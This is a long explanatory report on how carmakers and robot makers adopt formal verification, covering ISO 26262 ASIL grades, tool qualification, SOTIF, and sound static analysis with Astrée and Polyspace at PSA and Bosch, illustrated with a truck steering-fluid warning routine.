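# Which formal verification practices last in automotive and robotics engineering, and what that predicts for AI laboratories

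## What formal verification proves, and what adoption means here

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning, usually with the help of a tool, to show that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system covers. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, railway signalling, computer chips, cars and robots. It competes for time and money with testing, in which engineers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. Carmakers and robot makers have been trying formal verification for years, and their experience is relevant to AI laboratories, which now have to decide how much rigorous assurance to adopt and maintain.

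A small routine from a truck's power steering will serve as an example. Every 10 milliseconds it reads a sensor that detects whether the steering fluid is low, and then does the following:

```
if fluid_low:        counter = counter + 1
otherwise:           counter = counter - 1
if counter > 300:    counter = 300
if counter < 0:      counter = 0
if counter == 300:   warning = on
if counter == 0:     warning = off
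```

The counter starts at 0 with the warning lamp off. Three hundred calls, one every 10 ms, take three seconds, so a brief false reading does not make the lamp flicker. The routine here is modelled on one in Scania's trucks. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original. Later sections apply each technique to the routine here.

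### Proof and testing

A tester might hold the sensor at "low" for three seconds and check that the lamp comes on. This tests only one history of sensor readings. The routine runs 300 times in three seconds, with two possible readings each time, so there are 2^300 possible histories, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. No test programme can run them all. A proof that the counter stays in range needs only one step of reasoning. Whatever the counter was before a call, the two middle lines leave it between 0 and 300 afterwards. It starts at 0, so it stays in range for as long as the truck runs.

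The difference is clearest with faults that appear only after a long and unlikely chain of events. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Amazon in which engineers modelled a protocol for copying data between machines and found a fault that took 35 steps to appear. Code reviews and quality checks had already missed it.

A proof covers only what its model contains, so testing still has an advantage. A test drive exercises the real sensor, processor and compiled code, including anything nobody thought to describe.

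### Specifications

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or never do. Suppose the requirement for the steering routine reads "warn the driver when the fluid has been low for three seconds". If the sensor keeps reporting two low readings and then a normal one, the counter gains one every three calls. The lamp then comes on after about nine seconds, although the fluid was never continuously low for more than a few hundredths of a second. Whether that is a fault depends on what the engineers meant, which no tool can find out for them.

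A specification can also be precise and leave too much out. For example, a routine that never switches the lamp off satisfies the specification "If the last 300 readings were all low, the lamp is on." In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) had language models write code for Scania. They tried to prove the new code against its specification and also compared it with the handwritten original, in case the specification had missed something the original did.

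*Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of work at the same company, describes requirements so ambiguous that the team had to read the code to understand them. The team then wondered whether they had proved only that the code does what it does.

This problem mostly doesn't apply to run-time errors, such as division by zero, overflow or an access outside an array. These are wrong in any product, so a tool can look for them without a product-specific requirement.

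### Soundness and false alarms

An analysis is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. If a sound tool finds no run-time errors in a program, the program has none, as long as the tool's assumptions hold. Ordinary bug-finding tools don't guarantee this.

When a sound tool cannot work out exactly what a program will do, it has to allow for more behaviour than can really occur, so it reports some errors that cannot happen, known as false alarms. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund, 2023), a paper from the parts supplier Bosch, gives a simple example. One function divides 1 by the result of a second function, which always returns at least 1. A tool that analyses only the first function must allow for a zero, so it warns of a division by zero. The warning goes away once the tool has analysed both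 functions.

Someone has to investigate each alarm, and developers who keep finding no fault tend to see the analysis as a burden. When a tool cannot prove that a routine meets its specification, someone also has to determine whether the routine is faulty or the tool was unable to complete the proof.

### What a proof takes for granted

The three-second delay in the example depends on the scheduler calling the routine every 10 ms. If an overloaded processor calls it only every 12 ms, the lamp comes on after 3.6 seconds, even though the proof about the counter still holds.

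Robot software has this problem on a larger scale. Control theory provides guarantees, such as stability, but engineers often design controllers as if they acted continuously, while the software acts in discrete steps. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software. Programmers tended to let the surrounding framework handle the conversion to discrete steps, often without any safety mechanism, and the study found no systematic check that the theoretical guarantees still held.

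Verifying a model of a program can give engineers some knowledge of how dependable the running program is, because they can write down the proof's assumptions and inspect them. The philosopher James Fetzer doubted that it could give any, as *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) recounts. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, publish their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. It lists handwritten assembly code, boot code and cache handling as places where faults may remain, and people review those parts by hand. On some processors the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, because a tool verifies the compiler's output.

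Faults turn up outside the boundary of a proof. lean-zip is a compression program whose author proved the compression and decompression steps correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes two faults, one in the module that reads archive headers, which had not been verified, and one in Lean's own run-time system, which is assumed correct in every Lean proof. Proofs also depend on the proof checker being correct. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits (2026) showed that a bug in Lean, since patched, made it accept a bogus proof.

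A correct program can still be dangerous, for example when a camera does not detect a pedestrian in low sun. Carmakers have a separate standard, SOTIF, for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

### How carmakers and robot makers build software

A vehicle's functions run on electronic control units (ECUs), embedded computers that control the brakes, engine, gearbox and other systems. Each safety function has an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous its development must be. Scania's trucks contain tens of ECUs, and the most advanced cars may have over 100, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026). Manufacturers are now moving functions onto fewer, more powerful central computers and sending new software over the air.

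Much of the software comes from suppliers. *When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (2025) describes a parts supplier that can update its component remotely only if the carmaker wants and enables it. The supplier also used to provide some of the control logic, but carmakers are taking that over. This division matters because one firm's proofs rely on assumptions about another firm's code. Nyberg and colleagues imagine a signal that one system produces and another consumes. If the two teams interpret the signal differently, each can prove its own system correct and the combination can still fail.

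Engineers often draw control software in Simulink instead of writing the code by hand. In a Simulink diagram, blocks stand for operations such as adding or comparing, and lines carry signals between them. Engineers can simulate the diagram on a PC, and a code generator then turns it into C. *An Activity-Based Quality Model for Maintainability* (2017) describes how the truck maker MAN worked this way. In *A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins* (Pfeiffer, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), experts in the German car industry named Simulink most often as their tool for simulation models. Many also sketched designs in PowerPoint, so part of what engineers intend exists only in a form that verification tools cannot use.

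Even with a complete set of diagrams, a whole system can be hard to analyse. Renault's engine software had about 200 modules, and loading them all into Simulink took about 10 hours, according to *Full Virtualization of Renault's Engine Management Software and Application to System Development* (2018). Developers generally tested the complete software only once the generated C code was running on the target hardware.

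The Bosch team analysed one old control system with about two million lines of C in some 3,000 files. Code that old and large seldom has contracts, which state what each function may assume when called and what it must then guarantee, and the team considered it infeasible to add them by hand.

Some of the software that Scania puts into production also changes every week, though a single update usually contains little that is new. A change can invalidate a proof, so a technique that a machine can rerun overnight has a better chance here than one that takes an expert several weeks per module. Experts are also scarce. Most of Scania's embedded-systems engineers trained in mechanical engineering, electrical engineering or applied physics, and few in computer science.

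Robot software is more fragmented. Many industrial robots have proprietary control languages, which often tie a program to a single application (*A Model-Driven Engineering Approach for ROS using Ontological Semantics*, 2016). Other developers build on ROS, an open-source framework that connects ready-made components. In *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020), a survey of people who build service robots, 82% of respondents frequently reused source code, but only 47% frequently reused documentation. To make components work together, 72% relied on the team's experience. That may be a sensible way to get a robot running, but it leaves little written down to base a proof on.

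### Four levels of adoption

"Company X uses formal verification" can mean almost anything, from a summer project to a step that every release has to pass. Four terms keep the cases apart:

- trial: someone has tried the technique on selected code;
- production use: a firm applies it to products that it ships;
- routine use: it is normal practice at several firms;
- abandoned: a firm tried it and dropped it.

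A researcher who proves the steering-fluid routine correct has run a trial, even if the routine runs in thousands of trucks. A doctoral student's project inside a company is also a trial, however impressive the result. Production use begins when the manufacturer makes the proof part of its own work on the version it ships. Routine use requires several firms to do this, because one enthusiastic team can sustain a practice on its own, and the practice can leave with the team.

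### Why the published record leans towards success

Most of what outsiders know about industrial use comes from case studies, which deserve suspicion because a firm that drops a technique gains little by writing about it, while a company that sells a verification tool benefits from publicising satisfied customers. The Scania account is a rare exception. It reports a failure to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale after six case studies over eight years.

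It also matters who did the work. Much of the work at Scania was part of master's theses. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) write in *Formal Methods* that many success stories depend on an individual academic who pushes hard, builds a relationship with the company and adapts the tool to its software. Such a study can show that a technique works on real code, but not that the company's own engineers would keep using it after the academic leaves. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), a set of guidelines for research in the field, describes the field's case studies as not very mature, and several of its better examples come from academics working closely with practitioners.

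Figures for costs and savings are weaker still. Gleirscher and colleagues found that strong evidence of effectiveness is scarce, that much of the existing evidence is anecdotal, and that little of it comes from studies comparing methods. Bernardi and colleagues, who argue for formal verification, cite industry surveys that put typical savings at 30–50% when they discuss Airbus, but note that Airbus has published no financial estimates. Outsiders often can't check such results. Bosch shares neither its tool nor the code it analysed, and Scania's modules are proprietary.

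The evidence can also understate how much a technique helps or how widely it is used. A failure that never happened leaves nothing to measure, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, so the benefits of a technique that works are easy to miss. A firm that publishes a trial and then nothing more may have dropped the technique, or it may be using it every day and see no reason to write another paper.

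## What the safety standards ask of manufacturers

Carmakers have to fit formal verification into a safety process their industry has already agreed on. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. The second edition, from December 2018, extended it to trucks and buses. Following the standard is voluntary in principle, but carmakers usually enforce it throughout their supply chains, according to *ISO 26262, functional safety, and ASILs*, a guide from LDRA, which sells testing tools.

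### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers start with the whole vehicle. They combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales, which Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from the maker of the SCADE design tools, reproduces:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability);
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

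Exposure means how likely the driving situation is, not how often the part fails. When rating a hazard, engineers have to ignore any safety mechanism they plan to build in. A hazard rated zero on any scale needs no ASIL.

The standard gives the result as a table, which can be reproduced by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means the firm's ordinary quality processes are enough.

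Suppose a truck loses its power steering in a bend on a main road. The ratings here are illustrative, since each manufacturer makes its own. The truck could hit oncoming traffic, so severity is S3. Trucks go round bends on every trip, so exposure is E4. Most drivers could still turn the heavy wheel, so controllability is C2. The ratings add up to 9, which makes this ASIL C. If the same failure happens at walking pace in a yard, the ratings might be S1, E4 and C1, which add up to 6, or QM.

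The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the driver must not lose steering assistance without warning", and break it down into hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits the ASIL. If the design relies on the fluid warning from the earlier example to make the driver stop in time, the routine that switches on the lamp becomes ASIL C software.

If the team decides that drivers can control the truck easily (C1), the total drops to 8 and the routine drops to ASIL B. The standard no longer recommends formal verification at that level, as the grades below show.

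Engineers can also lower a rating through ASIL decomposition, which assigns a safety requirement redundantly to sufficiently independent parts. An ASIL C requirement can become one ASIL B and one ASIL A requirement, for instance if a separate pressure sensor with its own software can also light the lamp. Manufacturers can therefore address a severe hazard by adding redundancy, with less rigorous work on each piece of code.

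### The grades for formal verification

Part 6 of the standard, on software, contains tables of methods. Each method has a grade for each ASIL: "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation either way. These are some of the 2018 grades for verifying a software unit, meaning a small piece of software such as the warning routine:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
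|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Pair programming | + | + | + | + |

Formal verification never gets the top grade. Even for the most dangerous functions it ranks level with pair programming, in which two developers write code together at one screen. Of the 36 combinations of non-zero ratings, only four lead to ASIL C or D, so in the other 32 the standard makes no recommendation for formal verification at all. (That counts cells in a table. It doesn't show how often real hazards fall into each.)

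Formal verification gets the same grades for checking the software architecture, the plan of how the units fit together, with "o" at ASIL A and B and "+" at C and D. The table for checking the integrated software doesn't list formal verification, but it does list abstract interpretation, again with "+" at every ASIL. A firm can still use a proof at this stage, but nothing in the table encourages it. Differences in how two teams interpret the same signal can also cause problems at this stage.

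Semi-formal verification does better, and it suits the way carmakers already work. It uses notations such as Simulink diagrams, which have fixed drawing rules but may leave some of their meaning open. For example, engineers can generate test inputs from a diagram and check that the code behaves as the diagram does. This form of testing can find many faults, but it can't prove that none remain.

Neither of the two rows on static analysis requires a sound tool. A footnote defines static code analysis to include searching the source text for patterns that match known faults, or for breaches of coding guidelines, which a tool can do without being sound. The row on abstract interpretation covers a broad family of "extended" analyses, including checks for uninitialised variables. A firm can therefore satisfy the highly recommended row with an ordinary bug-finder.

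Tool vendors interpret these rows in ways that suit their products. AbsInt, which sells the sound analyser Astrée, argues that sound static analysis is a formal method, which is reasonable because such analysis proves the absence of certain errors. Black Duck, in a white paper about its own analyser, Coverity, describes static analysis as a formal verification method for checking coding guidelines. But Coverity's safety manual covers the risk of false negatives (missed errors), so the tool is not sound.

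### What a recommendation obliges a firm to do

Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles* explains how to read its tables in the opening clauses. If a table numbers its methods 1, 2, 3, a firm has to apply all the recommended and highly recommended ones, or explain why its substitutes meet the requirement. Methods lettered 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives. The firm has to choose an appropriate combination of these and give a rationale for its choice, and it should prefer methods with higher recommendation grades.

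All the methods in the table above are lettered alternatives, so a supplier of ASIL D software can choose inspection, semi-formal verification, static code analysis and several kinds of test. It must explain why this combination is enough, but need not separately justify leaving out formal verification.

NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which maps the company's own development process to the standard, shows how easily a firm can decline a method rated "+". NVIDIA neither requires nor recommends pair programming, on the grounds that its engineers live in different places, often work from home and type at different speeds. A firm could decline formal verification at ASIL D, also rated "+", just as briefly by saying that experts are scarce.

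The same freedom also makes it easier to rely on proof. The rules allow a single method if the firm can justify it, and they use "should", not "shall", about preferring methods with higher grades. NVIDIA uses this freedom to skip tests for requirements it has proved.

### Trusting the tools

A proof from a faulty tool is unreliable, so Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires firms to consider how far they can trust their software tools. The firm first decides whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If not, the tool needs no further evidence. If so, the firm estimates how likely somebody is to prevent or notice the malfunction. High confidence puts the tool in tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), medium confidence in TCL2 and low confidence in TCL3. Tools at TCL1 need no qualification.

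This discourages firms from replacing tests with proof, because the burden of qualifying the prover arrives when proof would start to save money. A prover that wrongly reports "proved" can let an error through. If the firm still runs all its usual tests, it can argue that they would expose most such mistakes, so the prover may need little or no qualification, but then the proof has saved no testing. If the firm drops the tests, hardly anything remains to catch the prover's mistake before it reaches the vehicle, and the prover falls into TCL3.

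For TCL3 tools at ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool, typically by running a large test suite against its requirements, or developing it according to a safety standard. A long record of use and an evaluation of how the tool was developed are only recommended ("+") at these levels, although they are highly recommended ("++") at ASIL A and B.

A vendor can do the qualification work once and spread the cost over many customers. Coverity comes with a certificate from the testing company TÜV SÜD and a kit that checks whether the tool works properly in the customer's build environment. A university group seldom has the money or the reason to produce anything similar, so a carmaker that wants to use an academic prover has to do the qualification itself. This gives established commercial tools an advantage that has little to do with how much they can prove. Coverity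 can miss errors but is still qualified for use up to ASIL D, because qualification concerns whether a tool does its stated job reliably.

Ansys has qualified its code generator and testing tools at TCL3, but its formal verifier "is not a qualified tool", according to the handbook. A likely reason is that qualifying the generator and testing tools saves customers more work. Ansys argues that customers who use its qualified generator and test environment can skip the comparison of model and code that ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL C and D.

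An unqualified verifier is still useful for finding faults. Ansys uses the example of a cruise control that, when off, must leave the throttle to the driver's accelerator pedal. If the verifier finds a sequence of inputs that breaks this rule, engineers can replay it and confirm the fault without trusting the tool. A report that no such sequence exists is harder to use as safety evidence.

### The next edition

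The 2018 grades still apply. ISO reviewed and confirmed *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) in 2024, and has since marked it for revision. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the new Part 6 as a working draft begun in October 2024.

Omnex, a training and consulting firm, expects a second draft of version 3 of ISO 26262 at the end of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had predicted publication in 2027. Part 6 has attracted the most comments so far, about 300. The gaps Omnex wants the committees to close include the validation of machine learning, measures of how completely a set of scenarios covers driving conditions, and assurance while the vehicle is running. Formal verification of ordinary code is not on its list.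 The grades could still change, but the pressure for revision seems to come mainly from automated driving and AI.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, separates malfunctions from two other causes of unsafe behaviour: malicious action and the intended behaviour itself. Intended behaviour falls under ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which would apply if an emergency braking system's camera missed a pedestrian in low sun.

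SOTIF sorts the scenarios that a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | dry road, pedestrian clearly visible | low sun, after engineers have found the problem |
| **Unknown** | an unusual situation nobody thought of, which the car happens to handle | low sun, before anyone has noticed |

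Manufacturers have to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. For known ones, they can improve the sensor, change the software or restrict where the function operates. They have to search for unknown ones through analysis, test drives and tests of many simulated scenarios, so that engineers can then work on the problems they find. Some unknown unsafe scenarios will remain, so the manufacturer also has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

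A proof about the braking code can't find unknown scenarios, because nobody has put them into the proof's model. Suppose engineers prove that the brakes engage whenever the list of detected objects contains a pedestrian within stopping distance. If the camera misses a pedestrian in low sun, the list stays empty and the car doesn't brake, even though the code behaves exactly as proved.

Proof becomes useful again once engineers discover that glare is a problem. They could add a sensor that detects glare and prove that the car slows down whenever the sensor reports it. They would still need road tests to find out whether the sensor detects glare reliably and whether slowing down is enough.

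The problem is harder when the software that recognises pedestrians is a neural network trained on examples. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles, including cases in which a network's output is not good enough. Formal verification is of limited use here because it needs precise requirements, such as that a counter must stay between 0 and 300, and nobody has a precise statement of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Engineers can try to prove narrower properties, for instance that slightly brightening one particular image doesn't change the network's answer, but such a proof doesn't cover other images.

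Methods for judging such systems are still developing. According to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, work began in June 2026 on an ISO technical report with that title. ISO technical reports provide information and do not set requirements, so the finished report would not oblige manufacturers to prove anything.

### Robots and machinery

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation around it. The standard requires safety functions, such as stopping when someone opens a gate, limiting speed, or keeping a calculated distance from people. The previous edition set one default reliability level for the safety-related controls, while the 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for individual functions.

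The levels come from ISO 13849, which covers safety-related controls in machinery generally. Much as they do for cars, engineers consider how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. They then assign a performance level from "a" to "e". Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows between one dangerous failure every ten million hours and one every million hours (about 114 years of continuous operation).

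Figures like these suit relays and sensors, which wear out or break at random. A software fault appears every time the conditions for it arise. ISO 13849 therefore deals with software mainly through the development process, with written specifications, reviews, coding rules and tests. For the most demanding embedded software, it refers manufacturers to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, from which ISO 26262 is adapted.

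IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The 2010 edition of its software part makes no recommendation for formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. But the machinery standards stop at performance level e, which corresponds to SIL 3, so a robot maker who follows them never reaches the level at which formal proof is highly recommended. IEC 61508 is under revision, and IEC (2025) has asked a committee to vote on a draft of its guidance on how to apply the standard.

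### Do standards drive adoption?

Standards influence which tools suppliers buy. A carmaker can require its suppliers to follow ISO 26262, and the suppliers then need evidence for each table. Vendors sell tools that produce this evidence, and there is a ready market for methods rated "++" at every ASIL. Black Duck and Ansys both organise their handbooks around the tables, row by row.

It is less clear that the grade caused the practice. Committees tend to write down what competent firms already do, and LDRA notes that ISO 26262 acknowledges existing good practice in the car industry. The MISRA guidelines for writing C code, which Part 6 cites as an example, date from 1998, 13 years before the standard's first edition. Some of the agreement between the tables and industrial practice probably exists because practice shaped the tables.

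The standards are unlikely to have been the main reason manufacturers use formal verification. They recommend it ("+") only at ASIL C and D, and only as one of several alternatives, so firms can ignore it. The recommendation doesn't appear to have grown stronger either, since AbsInt's account of the 2011 edition gives the same grade for checking the architecture at ASIL C and D. Formal techniques failed to spread at Scania, but this is weak evidence about the standards' influence, because Nyberg and colleagues published their account in 2018 and the standard covered trucks only from the end of that year.

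Ward still sees "tick box" attitudes to ISO 26262, even though the industry has nearly 20 years of experience developing and applying it. A firm with that attitude will look for the cheapest acceptable way to fill in a table, which for formal verification means leaving it out. A firm that does adopt formal verification probably expects another benefit, such as fewer tests or fewer late faults.

Comparing two rows of the table can test this. At ASIL C and D, formal verification and static analysis based on abstract interpretation have the same grade. If car firms use one much more than the other for software at these levels, the grades cannot explain the difference, and the cost of using each technique is the more likely explanation.

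## Static analysis that proves the absence of run-time errors

Abstract interpretation is arguably the most established formal technique in car software development. It finds run-time errors in ordinary C code by analyzing a program with sets of possible values instead of single values. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the theory in 1977. Carmakers and their suppliers mostly know it through two commercial tools, Astrée and Polyspace Code Prover.

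### Following the counter

The steering-fluid routine shows how the analysis works. An interval is the simplest way to describe a set of numbers. For example, [0, 300] stands for every whole number from 0 to 300. An analyser that uses intervals doesn't need the sensor's reading in advance, because it follows both possibilities.

The counter starts at 0, so its interval before the first call is [0, 0]. If the fluid is low, the routine adds one and the interval becomes [1, 1]. Otherwise it becomes [−1, −1]. Both paths then continue through the same code, so the analyser joins the two intervals by taking the smallest interval that contains both, [−1, 1]. The line that caps the counter at 300 has no effect yet, and the next line replaces negative values with 0, which leaves [0, 1].

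The second call can start anywhere in [0, 1] and ends in [0, 2], the third ends in [0, 3], and so on. After 300 rounds the interval would stop growing. Real programs have much larger limits and loops inside loops, and some intervals would never stop growing, so analysers use a shortcut called widening. When a bound keeps rising, the analyser replaces it with a much larger value or infinity.

In this example widening gives [0, ∞), and the analyser runs the routine again from there. Adding or subtracting one gives [−1, ∞), the cap reduces this to [−1, 300], and the next line raises the lower bound to give [0, 300]. The analyser then checks this result with another run from [0, 300]. The two branches give [1, 301] and [−1, 299], which join to [−1, 301], and the two limiting lines bring this back to [0, 300]. The interval has stopped changing, so the analyser has reached a fixed point, and no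 call can take the counter outside [0, 300]. The earlier proof by hand gave the same range, but the analyser finds it automatically.

The counter stays in the range −1 to 301, even in the middle of a call. A signed 16-bit variable can hold any integer from −32,768 to 32,767, so the counter can't overflow.

If a programmer deletes the line with the cap, nothing brings the upper bound back from infinity, and the analyser correctly warns of an overflow. If the fluid stays low for about five and a half minutes, the counter passes 32,767 and typically wraps round to a large negative number. The next line sets it to 0 and the lamp goes out, although the fluid is still low. A tester who holds the sensor at "low" for three seconds would see the lamp come on and notice nothing wrong.

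The alternatives to widening are to restrict the analysis to finitely many cases or to ask users to help find facts such as "the counter stays between 0 and 300". Neither works well on tens of millions of lines of code, according to Cousot (2024).

### Where the false alarms come from

Joining intervals loses information. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot et al., 2009) gives the example of [1, 2] and [5, 6], which join to [1, 6], an interval that includes 3 and 4 even though the variable can never have those values. If the program later divides by the variable minus 4, the analyser has to warn about a division by zero that cannot happen.

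Intervals also don't capture relationships between variables. *Automotive Embedded Software Design Using Formal Methods* (Todorov, 2020), a doctoral thesis on work at the French carmaker PSA, describes a program that sets X to 0 and Y to 1, or the other way round, and then divides by X + Y. The sum is always 1, but the analyser records only that each variable is 0 or 1, so it includes 0 among the possible sums and raises an alarm. An engineer can remove the alarm by telling Astrée to analyse the two cases separately and join them after the division. This takes more time and memory, so engineers do it only where needed.

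One of Astrée's more specialised ways of describing values relates a variable to the number of clock ticks since the program started. For example, a counter without a cap might rise by at most one every 10 ms. If the unit never runs for more than 10 hours at a stretch, the counter can't exceed 3.6 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit variable.

Researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001 to meet a need at Airbus. Four or five of them worked on it for about seven years. They designed it for one family of programs, control software generated from diagrams and organised around a single large loop. False alarms are very rare on such programs, but Cousot and colleagues warned that the tool was likely to be imprecise on others. It also couldn't yet handle several tasks running at once. Car software usually has many tasks and mixes generated and handwritten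 code.

Polyspace is slightly older. A French company of that name started in 1999, partly in response to the 1996 loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer. MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, now sells the tool.

### Early runs on trucks and cars

AbsInt, the German firm that sells Astrée, later extended it to programs with several tasks. *Finding all Potential Run-Time Errors and Data Races in Automotive Software* (Kästner, Miné and colleagues, 2017), a study by AbsInt, Daimler and several research institutes, describes tests of the new version on two control units. The new version checked for run-time errors and data races, in which two tasks use the same variable at the same time without a lock and at least one changes it.

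One project was part of a brake control unit for trucks, with 177,608 lines of C and two tasks. The analysis took 56 minutes and reported 776 places with possible run-time errors. It also reported data races on four variables, and the team confirmed all four.

The other project was the complete software of a tank control unit, with about 2.85 million lines and 11 tasks. Astrée's first run took 17 hours and reported 1,657 places with possible run-time errors and 1,142 variables with possible data races. Many of these races involved tasks that never run at the same time. The team then replaced two standard components with simplified stand-ins and gave Astrée the tasks' priorities and starting order. This reduced the reports to 1,208 places and 215 variables, but the run still took more than 16 hours.

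These figures show how much work an engineer may face at the start. Someone who needed 10 minutes for each of the 1,208 places would take about five working weeks. The figures don't show how many faults the software had. The team deliberately chose early versions with known problems, used default settings and corrected nothing between runs.

*Formal verification of automotive embedded software* (Todorov, Boulanger and Taha, 2018) reports more encouraging results from PSA, which ran both Polyspace and Astrée on 300,000 lines of C. The analysers produced few enough false alarms for engineers to work through, despite sound analysers' reputation for producing too many. The trials also showed that code generated by Simulink and similar tools can contain run-time errors that testers would find difficult or impossible to detect, contrary to a belief among users of these tools that generated code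 needs no checking.

Both tools are sound, but they reported different numbers of alarms because each adds its own false alarms. Engineers can also disagree about what counts as an error. Todorov and colleagues give the example of a program that flips all the bits of an 8-bit number. In C the intermediate result is negative, and storing it back in 8 bits changes its value, which is often what the programmer wanted.

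In 2020 PSA tried Astrée on a new module that keeps a car's lights on unless the driver turns them off. The module had already passed all its test scenarios. Astrée raised three alarms. One concerned a variable that always had a starting value according to information in the design tool, but that information was lost when the tool generated the C code. The other two were overflows that really could occur and could cause an endless loop. After the engineers had dealt with all three, Astrée proved that the module had no run-time errors left.

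This is the full proof that the technique is meant to provide, but it covers only one module. Todorov found that analysing a complete control unit took more than 128 GB of memory. All of this was trial use, led by a doctoral student inside the company.

### Bosch moves the analysis to single modules

Among the firms that have published their experience, Bosch has gone furthest. According to AbsInt's *Static Analysis at Bosch* (2019), the company has had a worldwide licence for Astrée since spring 2018. Its steering division was the pilot. Developers there type `make astree`, and a script sets up the analysis of their module, taking file names from the build system and value ranges from the interface specification. Their comments on each alarm go into a central store, and the team can reuse them when it analyses the integrated software. AbsInt reports that the division replaced its older tools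 and made significant savings, but gives no figures.

A vendor's press release is weak evidence that engineers use a tool, but Bosch's own researchers have provided stronger evidence. In 2023, five years after the licence began, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues were still building on Astrée and reported that developers used their framework every day on projects with over a million lines of code.

Their study is about a choice that every user of the technique faces. A team can wait until all the modules exist and analyse the whole system, but by then faults are expensive to fix, and the run may take days. Or developers can analyse each module as they write it, while they still remember the code. The analyser then has no information about how the rest of the system will use the module, so it has to allow for any input and raises many false alarms.

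The Bosch framework analyses single modules and supplies the missing context automatically. It works in three steps:

1. It writes a small test program around the module. This program calls the module's functions in every possible order with every possible input. Wherever the module calls a function that doesn't exist yet, a stand-in returns any value at all.
2. It narrows these possibilities with contracts. Some come from the interface descriptions that car firms already exchange, which may state, for example, that a value lies between 0 and 32,000.
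3. It derives further contracts from Astrée's own results and stores them in a database for the analysis of other modules. It repeats the process until the contracts stop changing.

In the steering example, another module might use the counter to look up an entry in a table with 301 rows. If Astrée analyses that module alone, it raises an alarm, because the counter could have any value. Once Astrée has analysed the warning routine, the database contains the contract "the counter is between 0 and 300", and the alarm disappears.

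The contracts describe only simple facts, such as value ranges and array lengths. They can't express what a function is for, but Astrée can check them with little computation.

The team tested the framework on three systems that Bosch was developing. The table gives the number of alarms and, in brackets, the share of the code that the analysis reached:

| System | Whole system | Modules, almost no context | Modules, inferred contracts | Modules, handwritten contracts added |
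|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (17,000 lines) | 131 (83.7%) | 131 (90.4%) | 108 (89.4%) | 102 (89.4%) |
| Braking (6,000 lines) | 21 (64.8%) | 92 (93.8%) | 12 (99.3%) | not needed |
| Cruise control (7,000 lines) | 190 (75.8%) | 304 (99.8%) | 301 (99.8%) | 173 (99.8%) |

Inferred contracts worked best on the braking software. Without context, module analysis raised more than four times as many alarms as whole-system analysis, which raised 21. With 147 inferred contracts, module analysis raised 12 and covered almost all of the code. Some of the remaining alarms were false because the contracts could not express the fact that would have ruled them out. For instance, they could not express that neighbouring entries in a table always differ, so dividing by the difference between them raised a false alarm.

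For the cruise control, automatic inference removed only 3 of the 304 alarms. The modules depended on each other in complicated ways, and experts had to write 13 contracts by hand to bring the number down to 173. The driver-assistance system was in between, and many of its remaining alarms came from special compiler functions that Astrée didn't recognize and from loops written to wait for the unit to restart.

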